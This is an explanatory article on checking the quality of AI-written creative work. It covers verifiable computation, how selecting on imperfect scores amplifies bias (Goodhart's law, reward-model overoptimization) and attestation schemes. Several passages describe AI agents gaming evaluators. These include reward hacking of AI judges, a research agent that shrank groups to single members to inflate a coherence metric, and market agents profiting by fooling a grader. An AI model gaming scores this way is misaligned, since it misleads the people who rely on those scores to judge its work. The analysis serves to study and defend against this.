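# Verifying the quality of subjective and creative work that cannot be checked by recomputation

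## What recomputation can check and what it leaves open

Verifying the quality of creative work means establishing, in a way others can rely on, how good a story, essay or design is. Editors, examiners and prize juries do this by reading the work and forming an opinion. The problem takes a newer form when software writes the work in large quantities and people use a score to decide which software to copy, train further or pay. They have to trust the score, usually without having read most of the work, and the producers of the work gain from a high score.

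Computer science has strong methods for the related problem of trusting a computation that ran on somebody else's machine. These methods, known as verifiable computation, amount to recomputation, which means running the same computation again, in full or in part, or checking a proof that it ran correctly. Some of the people who build these methods claim that they ensure more than correct arithmetic. In *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)*, a paper from the company Warden Labs, Dallachiesa, Pitasi and colleagues (2025) write that verifiability "acts as a proxy for ensuring quality and reliability". That is fair for some kinds of work but not for stories, because the methods guarantee only that the computation ran correctly.

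In the standard setting, a verifier sends a program *p* and an input *x* to a prover, the prover returns an output *y*, and the verifier wants to know whether *y* = *p*(*x*). *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them*, a review article in *Communications of the ACM*, words the claim as "this program, when executed on this input, produces that output". To test this claim, the verifier must know the program, the output, and either the input or a digital fingerprint of it. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) add in a footnote to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that in any such protocol the two sides must first agree on which function the prover is supposed to compute. Agreeing on the function is trivial for a tax calculation, but it is most of the difficulty for a story.

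### Running the job again

The simplest check is to repeat the whole job and compare the outputs. This gives complete confidence but doubles the computation, so Dallachiesa and colleagues propose repeating each job only with some probability δ. With δ at 10%, a single false output escapes nine times in ten, while a prover who falsifies thirty outputs escapes every check only about 4% of the time (0.9 to the thirtieth power). Spot checks are therefore much better at catching habitual cheating than a rare, well-chosen lie. Another method is to give the job to several machines and compare their outputs. The review article points out that this relies on the machines failing independently, and cloud providers tend to run the same hardware and software throughout.

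Repeating a job is also a valid check only if an honest repeat gives the same output, and with language models it often does not. Computers round after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and the order in which a server adds numbers depends on how many other users' requests are in the same batch. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave one large model the same request about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model set to always choose its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). It produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers changed the arithmetic so that its order no longer depended on the batch, all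 1,000 responses were identical.

That repair slowed things down. In a speed test on a smaller model, a workload that normally took 26 seconds took 42. The slowdown has since shrunk considerably. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) fix the batch shape without changing the arithmetic routines, and they report 0.5 to 0.8% more delay than ordinary batching. Their guarantee applies within one deployment, with the same hardware, software versions and batch size on every run. *DiFR* (2025) observes that under conditions like these, one repeat and an exact comparison are enough. But commercial services often mix chip types and software stacks, and an outsider who wants to repeat their work seldom has a matching set-up.

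### A proof that is cheaper to check than the job

A prover can instead send a proof along with the output, based on a transcript of every intermediate value in the computation. If the output is wrong, no valid transcript for it exists. Reading the whole transcript would be as much work for the verifier as doing the computation, so the prover encodes it in a longer, redundant form that lets the verifier detect an invalid transcript by checking a few random places. The prover must not know those places in advance. Commonly, the prover first commits to the encoded transcript by publishing a short cryptographic fingerprint of it, and only then learns which places the verifier will check.

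Neural networks suit this treatment because most of their work consists of long sums of products. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the sumcheck protocol, on which most proofs for large models rely. It lets a verifier check a claimed total of 2ⁿ terms in only *n* rounds. Each time, the prover supplies a simple polynomial that has to fit what it claimed before, and the verifier picks a random number that determines what the prover must show next. A sum of about a million terms takes twenty rounds, and a prover who started from a false total will almost certainly contradict itself.

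Most of the computation goes into producing the proof. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, early 2025) put this at 10,000 times the computation of the job itself, or more. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports 41 to 50 times for a model with 32 billion parameters. Producing the proof for a text of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one GPU, or about 6.4 cents at public prices. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports about 72 times for FlashProve, a system that proves the output of a 400-billion-parameter model.

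Checking one of Solberg's proofs takes 19 seconds on a single ordinary processor core, while the job itself takes about two seconds on the GPU. The verifier saves equipment rather than time, since it needs neither a GPU nor a copy of the model. Even a perfect proof covers only a version of the model rebuilt in whole-number arithmetic, which picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions on a standard test text.

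Some variants are much faster but offer weaker guarantees. In the protocol of Anchuri and colleagues, the prover commits to its intermediate values, and the verifier follows a few random paths back through the network from output to input, checking the arithmetic at each point. Proving then takes milliseconds, but the protocol is formally guaranteed only to detect that the prover used a substantially different model. The evidence that it detects more inventive cheating is experimental.

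### Settling a dispute at a single step

The remaining approach needs no proof unless somebody disagrees. A client gives the same job to two or more providers and accepts the result if their outputs match. If the outputs differ, the providers' computations must have diverged at some step, and a referee with little computing power can find it. *opML* (2024), a design for machine learning on blockchains, finds this step by repeated halving. The two sides agree on the starting state and disagree on the final one, so they compare their states at the midpoint. If those match, they search the second half; otherwise, they search the first. About twenty rounds are enough to narrow a million steps to one, and the referee executes only that step.

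Arun and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, adapted the procedure to neural networks, whose states can take up many gigabytes. In their version, providers exchange fingerprints of saved states until they find the first training or inference step on which they differ, and then the first differing operation within that step, typically something like a matrix multiplication. The referee recomputes only that operation, which takes roughly a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. For a training job, providers who save 20 states at each level of the search repeat less than 6% of the original work to settle a dispute.

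The correct output wins if at least one provider is honest, which is a modest but necessary assumption. If every provider lies, the referee accepts a false output, and if they all tell the same lie, no dispute arises. Honest providers' outputs must also match bit for bit across different hardware, or the referee will rule against one of them over a rounding difference. *FlashProve-Next* reports that the software library Arun and colleagues wrote for this purpose slows inference on a single GPU by 58 to 98%.

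### Why a correct run can still produce a bad story

Suppose that *p* is a language model with fixed weights and a fixed random seed, *x* is a request for a story about a lighthouse keeper, and *y* is the story. Any of the methods above can establish that this model wrote this story in response to this request. But a dull story would pass just as a brilliant one would, because these methods compare the text only with the model's own output.

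To check the story's worth by recomputation, the parties would need a second program that takes a story and returns its worth, and they would have to accept that program as their definition of worth. Dallachiesa and colleagues build this requirement into their framework, where the specification is a function that serves as both the reference implementation and the criterion of correctness. Their worked example adds up the first ten prime numbers. A program can define the correct answer, 129, because nobody disputes what a prime number is. Many programs can give a story a score, but there is no comparable agreement about what the score should be.

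The parties could agree on a scoring rule in advance. A contest could announce that the best story is whichever scores highest under a named model with published instructions. The result could then be checked by recomputation or by a proof that the model ran correctly. This helps when the worry is a rigged result or a dispute over payment, but it establishes only which story won under the rule, not whether that story is good. If the model gives higher scores to sentimental endings, a story could win because of its sentimental ending, and the proof would still be valid.

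Cryptographers who work on certifying AI output draw a similar boundary. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose that an AI system return each answer with a machine-checkable proof that it satisfies a rule published by a named authority. The rule must be decidable, meaning that a program can always determine whether an answer satisfies it. Their case studies are tax computation, the compliance of self-driving vehicles and transparency in recommendations. They exclude free-form prose from the scheme, along with the question of whether the authority published the right rule. The second exclusion is more serious for creative work, because a contest organiser can always write down some rule.

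### How much of a piece of work is checkable

Types of work differ in how much of them an agreed rule can check. Some work has a checkable answer, such as a sum, a tax return, a mathematical proof in a formal language, or a program that must turn given inputs into given outputs. How the producer arrived at the answer often does not matter for such work, because the rule applies to the answer directly. Dallachiesa and colleagues' claim about quality is closest to true for this kind of work.

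Other work can be checked by recomputation only in part. A program can count the words in a report, confirm that the sources it cites exist, and look for the sections the client asked for. Checking whether a source supports the sentence that cites it is harder and usually takes a reader, and judging whether the report helps anyone make a decision is harder still.

The quality of a story, a poem or much design work depends nearly entirely on its audience's judgement. A few requirements may be checkable, such as a 1,000-word limit or a lighthouse in the plot, but a story can meet them all and still bore every reader. Because these requirements are the easiest to score, it is tempting to use them to judge the whole work.

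### A contest among a hundred writing agents

In a small example, 100 writing agents each submit a 1,000-word story. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions and settings. Each story gets a score, and the organiser keeps the ten agents with the highest scores and copies them, with small variations, until there are 100 again. The new agents write new stories, and the cycle repeats.

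The *evaluator* is whatever produces the scores, such as a person, a panel, a jury or a model. The *fitness score* is the number the evaluator assigns, which the organiser acts on. A *selector* is any process that repeatedly keeps, copies or pays whatever scores highest. The organiser's procedure is a selector, as are evolutionary search, several ways of training AI models, and a competitive market. *Quality* is what the people who want the stories care about, and the fitness score is meant to track it.

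In this contest, recomputation can confirm that each story came from the agent that submitted it and is the right length, that an automated evaluator gave the recorded scores, and that the organiser ranked the stories correctly and copied the right ten. All of these checks can pass even if the ten worst stories won. Since each round starts from the previous round's winners, a scoring mistake also affects what the next hundred agents write.

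Two further questions about the evaluator therefore need separate answers. *Reliability* is whether the verdict would repeat: would the same story get about the same score from another reader on the panel, on another day, or after a harmless change in the evaluator's instructions? *Validity* is whether the score measures quality at all. As a simplification that treats quality as a single number, the score of a story *w* is

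*F*(*w*) = *Q*(*w*) + *B*(*w*) + *e*,

where *Q* is quality, *B* is a systematic error that comes back whenever the evaluator meets the same kind of story, and *e* is noise that changes from one verdict to the next. Poor reliability means a large *e*. Poor validity can come from either error, but only the noise yields to repetition. Suppose that readers would give a story 6 out of 10, that the evaluator adds a point for ornate vocabulary, and that its verdicts scatter around the resulting 7 with a standard deviation of one point. Averaging 25 independent verdicts cuts the scatter to a fifth of a point. The average still settles near 7.

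An evaluator that counted adjectives would give the same text the same score every time, but the score would be almost useless as a measure of quality. A thoughtful reader can judge quality better, but her scores may drift by two points between morning and evening. Averaging her scores with those of a few similar readers would reduce this inconsistency somewhat.

Bit-exact repetition provides less reliability than it seems to. If an AI model serves as the evaluator and the organiser fixes its random seed, every repeat will produce the same score for the same story, because the random noise in the score is fixed too. A different seed, or the same instructions in slightly different words, might have put a different ten agents through. To measure reliability, the organiser has to vary the things that shouldn't matter and see how much the scores change. Validity is harder to measure, because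 the organiser can't find *B* by collecting more scores from the same evaluator. The organiser needs outside verdicts, ultimately from the readers the stories are for, and those readers will not always agree.

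## How selection magnifies errors in a score

The harm from a wrong score depends on how people use it. A magazine editor who trusts a wrong score once prints one disappointing story. In the contest among writing agents, the winners are copied, so the error persists into later rounds. Basic statistics can predict how large this effect becomes and which kinds of error cause it.

The starting point is the earlier split of the fitness score into quality, bias and noise, written here as

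*S* = *Q* + *B* + *e*.

Copies of an agent inherit its quality *Q* and the habits, such as ornate vocabulary, that earn it the undeserved points *B*, but they do not inherit the noise *e*. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) writes an AI judge's score as the same sum and defines reward hacking as a rise in the bias term while true quality stays level or falls.

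### One choice and the winner's curse

Suppose first that the organiser wants only a single story. Quality, bias and noise are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) across the field, with variances of 1, 0.25 and 1. The score then has a variance of 2.25 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the correlation ρ between score and quality is 1/1.5, or 0.67.

The highest of *n* draws from a bell curve lies a predictable number of standard deviations above the average. For 100 draws the number is about 2.51. Since a story that scores one standard deviation higher is, on average, ρ standard deviations better, it follows that

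expected quality of the winner = ρ × E[max of *n*],

in standard deviations of quality. A perfect evaluator would find a story 2.51 above the average, and a worthless one would find an average story. This evaluator finds one at 1.67.

The winner's score overstates its quality. It is 2.51 × 1.5 = 3.76 points above the average, of which 1.67 come from quality, 0.42 from bias and 1.67 from noise. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize. Noise doesn't raise scores on average, but it probably raised the highest one. If a second reader with the same tastes scored the winner, its lead over the average would drop to about 2.09 points, which would still include the 0.42 points of bias.

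Choosing the top-scoring story is still the right decision, because no other story has a higher expected quality, but the organiser should expect less of it than its score suggests. Anyone who knows the variances can correct for this by multiplying the lead by 1/2.25. The correction doesn't change the ranking if the scores are equally noisy for every story. If experimental stories get noisier scores than conventional ones, they will win too often, and the organiser has to shrink their scores by more.

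Adding more stories to a contest helps less and less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the standard result that the expected maximum of *n* draws from a normal distribution grows roughly as the square root of 2 log *n*. Going from 100 stories to 1,000 raises the expected maximum from 2.51 to 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and going to 10,000 raises it to only 3.85.

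### Repeated choices and the breeder's equation

The contest goes on for many rounds, so the organiser needs to know how much better the next hundred agents will be than the present hundred. Keeping the top tenth of a large field gives a group whose average score is *i* standard deviations above the field's, where *i* = 1.755. (With exactly 100 agents the figure is nearer 1.73.) Each extra point of score predicts Cov(*Q*,*S*)/Var(*S*) extra points of quality, which is the slope of the line that best predicts quality from score. Multiplying the two gives *i* × Cov(*Q*,*S*)/SD(*S*). Noise is unrelated to quality, so Cov(*Q*,*S*) is just Var *Q* + Cov(*Q*,*B*), and

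change in *Q* per round = *i* × (Var *Q* + Cov(*Q*,*B*)) / SD(*S*).

Breeders of plants and animals use an equation of this form, the breeder's equation, to predict how much a trait will improve when they breed only from the best. It assumes that copies inherit *Q* and *B* in full and that the small variations in the copying cancel out on average. Bias has an equation of its own, with Var *B* in place of Var *Q*:

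change in *B* per round = *i* × (Var *B* + Cov(*Q*,*B*)) / SD(*S*).

The same selection procedure can give very different results early and late. Early on, the agents differ a lot in quality, and few have found anything that the evaluator overrates. Later, the survivors are all competent, so they differ less in quality than in how well they exploit the evaluator, and those that exploit it best tend to write worse stories.

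| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Var *Q* | 1 | 0.2 |
| Var *B* | 0.25 | 1 |
| Cov(*Q*,*B*) | 0 | −0.3 |
| Noise variance | 1 | 1 |
| SD(*S*) | 1.5 | 1.26 |
| Change in *Q* | +1.17 | −0.14 |
| Change in *B* | +0.29 | +0.97 |
| Change in average score | +1.46 | +0.83 |

In the early case, selection works well. Quality rises by 1.17 per round, and only a fifth of the improvement in the score is false. In the late case, the average score still rises by 0.83, but quality falls by 0.14. Because the score rises in both cases, the organiser needs a *reference judge* to tell them apart. This is a stronger evaluator that takes no part in choosing the winners and is used only to check whether quality rises with the score.

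Noise slows selection, whereas inheritable bias changes its direction. If the noise variance in the early case increases from 1 to 4, quality rises by 0.77 per round instead of 1.17 and bias by 0.19 instead of 0.29, so quality still gains four times as much as bias. In the late case, where selection is already lowering quality, removing the noise makes the evaluator perfectly consistent but speeds up the decline from 0.14 to 0.23 per round.

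The early case tends to turn into the late one even if nobody changes the rules. An agent can get into the top tenth by being good or by pleasing the evaluator, and the more it does of one, the less it needs of the other. Among the winners of the early round, the variance of quality has dropped from 1 to 0.63, while the variance of bias has barely changed (0.23). The covariance between them, which was zero, is now −0.09. New variation in the copies restores some of the lost variance, but if quality is hard to improve further and new tricks are easy to find, most of the new variation will be in bias. A fixed length makes this worse, because an agent that uses 200 of its 1,000 words on ornament has 200 fewer for the plot.

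A bias also spreads faster when the feature it favours is already relatively common in good answers. Wang and colleagues trained a small model against AI judges with a known bias added, such as a bonus for certain words or for self-praise. Before exploitation began, they measured how often the favoured feature occurred in good answers compared with poor ones. In three runs the feature was about equally common in both, and the model began to exploit the bias between training steps 68 and 116. In two runs the odds of finding the feature in a good answer were only about half those for a poor answer, and exploitation began at steps 460 and 478. The only other run in which exploitation appeared fell in between. Six runs are a small sample, but their order matches the equation for *B*, which predicts a faster rise when the covariance is higher.

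### Goodhart's law and its variants

This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and popularly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law covers several mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of them.

*Regressional* Goodhart is another name for the winner's curse. Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, which yields tall players who are generally worse than their height suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is the mildest of the four kinds because it makes gains smaller than they look but does not turn them into losses.

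With *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the work into a range where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Sometimes the evaluator learned a rule that was only approximately right. Among ordinary stories, a wider vocabulary may go with better writing, but selecting for the widest vocabulary produces stories overloaded with unusual words. In other cases the relationship itself changes past some point, as when the wind blows harder than an instrument can register. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a research agent that had to improve how a system sorted items into a hierarchy of groups, as measured by the groups' coherence. Smaller groups are more coherent, so the agent kept shrinking them until those at the deep levels had one member each. The engineers limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability. After that, in 15 runs with more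 than 150 iterations, the agent never met all three of their criteria at once.

*Causal* Goodhart arises when somebody acts on the measure, or on something connected with it, in a way that breaks the connection. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who drills pupils in test-taking, which raises their scores on two related tests but makes one score a worse predictor of the other. In the story contest, the organiser might notice that admired stories contain a lot of precise physical detail and tell every agent to supply it. If skilled writing caused both the detail and the admiration, the instruction produces the detail without the skill.

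*Adversarial* Goodhart involves agents with goals of their own. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) retells the story of French colonial Hanoi, where the government paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) points out that agents can cause these failures by accident as well as on purpose. In an evolutionary contest, a writing agent whose instructions happen to fool the evaluator gets copied, whether or not anything in the system represents that it is cheating.

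How badly selection goes wrong also depends on how the score's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the law, where pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong version, where it does harm. The paper proves that which version applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur.

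The formulas above assume bell curves, in which very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose instead that one story in a thousand contains an oddity that makes the evaluator give it the highest possible score regardless of its quality. Among ten stories, such a story appears about 1% of the time and hardly matters. Among 1,000 it appears 63% of the time, and among 10,000 it is nearly certain to win. The winner of the largest contest is then a story of average quality, and is worse than the winner of a much smaller contest.

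### Overoptimization curves for reward models

The best-known measurements of this decline come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The paper studied reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements the researchers wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its preferences as the truth. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

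One of their two methods of optimisation was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed the curve

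*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α is the rate of improvement at the start and β is the rate at which the small model's advice goes bad. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula after seeing results for *n* up to 1,000, and they then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

With best-of-*n*, the gain shrinks slowly as *n* increases past the peak, because *d* grows slowly. If the peak comes at *n* = 100, where *d* is about 1.9, a little over half the gain remains at *n* = 60,000, and losing all of it would take about five million candidates.

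Their other method was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself over many small steps. Its curve was *d*(α − β log *d*), and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The story contest resembles this method more than it resembles best-of-*n*, because each round starts from the last round's winners and can move further from the starting point. But neither formula comes from evolutionary selection, so the resemblance is a reason to expect a peak but can't be used to predict where it will be.

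Gao and colleagues use variants of Goodhart's law to interpret the two constants. They link α to regressional Goodhart, because it makes the true gain smaller than the apparent one from the start. They attribute β mainly to extremal Goodhart, as the answers move away from the small model's training data. They point out that the gold score would never fall if bell-curve noise were the only problem. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. A penalty for moving too far from the original model worked much like stopping early and did not raise the highest attainable gold score. They also calculated, but did not test, that training a new reward model with fresh verdicts at *k* points along the way would raise the final gold score by β*d* log *k*, but would not remove the regressional part of the problem.

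The main weakness of the design is that the gold model was itself a reward model. It may have shared some of the small models' blind spots, and the experiment could not detect where its scores differed from people's judgments. The paper also notes that its language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and it warns against extrapolating the results to models that can.

Similar curves have since appeared in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to training methods that have no separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports the same rise and fall across a wide range of simulated environments and reward functions.

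Aouad and colleagues returned to the original design in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, varying the number of training comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000 to measure how much more data would help. The largest true gain achievable with best-of-*n* selection grew only as the square root of log *M*, although for the smallest reward model they could not statistically rule out growth with log *M* itself. Under the square-root law, squaring the number of comparisons raises the maximum gain by about 41%. According to their theory, the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, so the number of candidates in best-of-*n* can grow about as fast as the data. An organiser who multiplies the candidates by a hundred without giving the evaluator more training data is therefore selecting harder than the theory supports.

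### A market as a selector

Selection can happen without anyone ranking the candidates. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an economy of agents that works this way. Every agent runs on the same language model and has a set of instructions, a condition for when to act, a fixed bid and a balance of money. At each step of a task, the agents whose conditions are met enter an auction, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it, and the last agent to act collects the reward for the task. An early agent therefore earns money by leaving the task in a state that later agents will pay to take over. All agents also pay periodic rent. Agents that run out of money disappear, and altered versions of the richest agents or repaired versions of the failed ones replace them.

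The results are good on several kinds of task. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a population of agents that could each write only short passages improved from 15.9% correct to 57.0% in its best run and 43.9% in its average run. A single unrestricted agent using the same language model scored 51.9%. On a chip-design task scored by energy use multiplied by running time, where lower is better, the economy averaged 39.3, compared with 43.1 for a single agent and 80.2 for a specialised conventional method.

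The task environment supplies the money and determines what earns it, although Qi and colleagues describe this evolution as proceeding "without centralized supervision or explicit global performance labeling". The auctions and payments only divide the credit among the agents. In chip design, an agent earns a reward when a hardware simulator confirms a new record. In a task about moving data cheaply between cloud regions, a verifier computes the cost of the agents' program. The mathematics problems have known answers. Even the answers to open-ended science questions carry scores of up to 1, so something outside the market has graded them.

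The economy's theorems lead to the same conclusion. Under stated conditions, the bids of surviving agents approach the expected payoff of the best available agent. If the payoff is *Q* + *B* + *e*, those bids approach *Q* + *B*. Another theorem shows that malicious agents eventually go bankrupt, but it defines a malicious agent as one that bids more than it brings in. An agent that profits by fooling the grader doesn't meet that definition, and it will prosper. A group of colluding agents can also survive if it takes in at least as much from outside as it pays out. When a simulator determines the payments, there may be little to exploit. If the same economy produced stories and an AI judge paid for them, the richest agents would be those that pleased the judge.

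### What a selector needs from an evaluator

The breeder's equation implies that the evaluator must make fine distinctions. Late in a contest the agents differ little in quality, and the evaluator has to tell a good story from a slightly better one. Suppose it marks out of ten and thirty of the hundred stories share the top mark. The organiser can then only draw lots among those thirty for the ten places, which lowers the selection intensity *i* from 1.755 to about 1.16 and loses a third of the progress. A pass-or-fail verdict causes the same problem once most agents pass. Adding decimals to the marks helps only if the decimals track quality.

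The evaluator should also have little *exploitable* bias, which is a narrower requirement than having no bias. A harsh reader who takes two points off every story does no damage, because Var *B* is zero and the ranking stays the same. A bias matters when agents differ in how much they gain from it and pass the difference on to their copies. A preference for stories about the sea is harmless if every story has to be about a lighthouse keeper, but any agent can exploit a preference for long sentences by writing longer ones.

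Fifty rounds of a hundred stories require 5,000 verdicts, or about 330 hours of reading at four minutes a story. Using 25 readers per story would bring that to more than 8,000 hours. It is often better to use fewer readers per story and accept noisier verdicts. In the early case, four readings per story instead of one would raise the gain in quality from 1.17 to 1.43 per round, but would take four times as much reading. Using the extra readings for three further rounds would achieve more, provided the agents kept varying. This favours quick, noisy evaluators, but only while their bias stays low, because extra rounds also give the bias more time to grow.

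The remaining requirement is that the score keeps tracking quality after the agents have spent many rounds adapting to it, which in the terms of the 2022 curves means a small β. An AI judge's accuracy on a fixed set of texts describes it only before selection began, so the organiser has to keep measuring by sending a random sample of each round's stories to the reference judge. A decline is hard to detect from one round to the next. If the reference judge's verdicts are as noisy as those in the late case, detecting a fall of 0.14 with reasonable confidence takes about 490 readings in each of the two rounds. If the same decline continues for five rounds, quality falls by about 0.7, and twenty readings at the start and twenty at the end are enough to detect it.

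## Attestation of the run, the maker and the reviewer

An organiser who cannot recompute a story's quality can still ask how the story and its score were produced. An *attestation* is a signed statement, by hardware, software or a person, that something happened in a stated way. The signer of a digital attestation holds a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true.

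An April 2026 essay on the blog Data Leverage describes four kinds of attestation for AI systems. An author could attest that she agreed to let a developer train on her textbook chapter, a doctor that he reviewed a hundred answers from a medical chatbot, a company that a particular answer came from its model, and a programmer that he used that model to build an app. The essay predicts demand from regulators, insurers, corporate and public buyers, and consumers. It explicitly assumes that attested inputs and evaluations will help to predict quality in at least some important domains. That is plausible in medicine, where an unqualified reviewer could miss a dangerous answer, but much less plausible for stories. In the contest among writing agents, the organiser could get signatures for the run that produced a story or a score, for the maker of the story, and for a reviewer's verdict, but only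 the verdict is about quality.

### The run: secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area inside a processor. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes how it isolates a program and its data from the operating system and even from people with physical access to the machine. Intel and Nvidia make chips with this feature.

*Remote attestation* lets a verifier elsewhere check what is running in the protected area. When a program loads, the chip computes its fingerprint. The chip then signs the fingerprint together with a random number the verifier has just sent, so nobody can pass off an old statement as new. The signing key traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one she expected. If the program also includes its output in the signed statement, she knows which program produced that output.

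In the story contest, the chip could attest that the agreed judge, with the agreed instructions, gave story 41 a score of 7.8. This adds little computation because it needs no second run or mathematical proof. But the verifier has to trust the manufacturer, the chip's design and the secrecy of its keys. She also needs someone to have read the program, because a fingerprint only identifies the code and doesn't show what it does.

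### The run: proofs of a model's evaluation

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a chip maker. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies them to companies that advertise a model's test results but keep its weights private. Customers normally have to trust such results. In the proposed scheme, the company publishes each of the model's outputs on the test set with a fingerprint of the weights and a *zero-knowledge proof*. The proof convinces a verifier that the company holds weights with this fingerprint and that they produced this output from this input, without revealing anything else.

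Anyone with the verification key can check the proofs. A customer who later suspects that the company has switched to a cheaper model can challenge the company to prove that weights with the same fingerprint produced the answer she received. The company can answer customers immediately and prove the answers later, a strategy South and colleagues call "predict, then prove". Random challenges then work as spot checks.

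The 2024 demonstrations used small models, including one that recognised handwritten digits and a language model that needed a separate proof for every token. Costs have fallen a great deal since, as Solberg's system for a 32-billion-parameter model shows. BlockEden.xyz's *Gensyn Judge* (2026), a company blog post, gives a figure of about 1,000 times, but this is relative to Proof-of-Logits, which proves the same thing without the privacy, so it is not comparable with Solberg's figure. At Solberg's reported speed and price, proving the 5,000 verdicts of a fifty-round contest, at 4,096 tokens each, would take one GPU about 128 hours and cost about $320. Hiding the judge's weights might add to that. The organiser would also have to adopt the whole-number version of the model as the official judge, because that is the version the proof covers.

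South and colleagues also discuss how much to publish. If every output is public, outsiders can look for faults that the test's designers never considered. Their example is a face recognition system that is accurate overall but much more accurate for white and male faces. A company can instead publish only a proven average, which protects its outputs from imitators but hides such patterns. The same choice arises with a story judge. A proof that it agreed with human readers on 85% of test pairs would be sound but could hide the fact that most of its errors were on comic stories. The proof would also cover only the test pairs, which the organiser chose before any agent had adapted to the judge.

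### Gensyn's reproducible judge

Gensyn, the company where Arun and colleagues developed their dispute procedure, has built an AI judge on top of it. According to Gensyn's *Introducing Judge*, most AI judges depend on commercial services whose owners can update the model without telling anyone, so nobody can confidently reproduce an old verdict. Judge runs on software that gives bit-identical results on different devices, which lets a referee resolve disputes over its verdicts. In the company's first demonstration, AI models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem while evidence appears step by step. Early correct bets pay more than late ones, and Judge settles the bets once all the evidence is out.

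In the post *Introducing REE*, Ortega, Decker and Boneville describe how Gensyn's Reproducible Execution Environment attests to a run. Each run produces a text and a receipt that ties the text to the model, the prompt and the settings. Another party can *validate* the receipt by checking that it is consistent and has not been tampered with, or *verify* it by repeating the run on their own hardware. Someone who repeats the run does not have to trust the operator. They add that a valid receipt does not show that the prompt was truthful, that the model was right or that the test was well designed.

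Some of the marketing claims more than this. In a press release for Delphi, its platform for betting on events, Gensyn (2026) promises that verifiable AI models will settle the bets, "removing the risk of human manipulation or bias". BlockEden.xyz calls Judge the only scheme in its comparison that targets output quality in a "verifiable, neutral way". Reproducibility stops an operator from quietly changing a verdict, but the judge's biases remain, as with any agreed scoring rule. Every honest provider will reproduce those biases exactly, so the referee will have no dispute to settle.

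An open and reproducible judge also lets entrants test their work before submitting it. Anyone who knows the model, the instructions and the random seed can privately score a thousand drafts and submit the best one. This is best-of-*n* sampling, with *n* unknown to the organiser. To prevent it, the organiser can publish only a cryptographic hash of the instructions before the contest and the instructions themselves afterwards, or keep the weights secret and use zero-knowledge proofs to show that they have not changed. Neither defence works for long in a contest with many rounds, because the scores gradually reveal which qualities the judge rewards.

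### The maker: signed histories and drafts

Provenance is the record of who or what made a work, and how. The best-known technical standard for it is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Data Leverage describes such standards as probably the clearest progress so far that consumers can see. A camera or editing program that follows the standard attaches a record to a file, stating for instance which device or software created the file and what edits followed. The record also includes a fingerprint of the content, and the camera or program signs the whole record. A reader's software recomputes the fingerprint, checks the signature and checks whether the signer is on its list of trusted signers.

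The reader has to trust that the signer recorded the history correctly. She also can't conclude much from a missing record, since many tools never create one and copying a text into another document usually loses it. For a story, the record would show at most which program saved the file, and a writer can type anything into a program that keeps accurate records.

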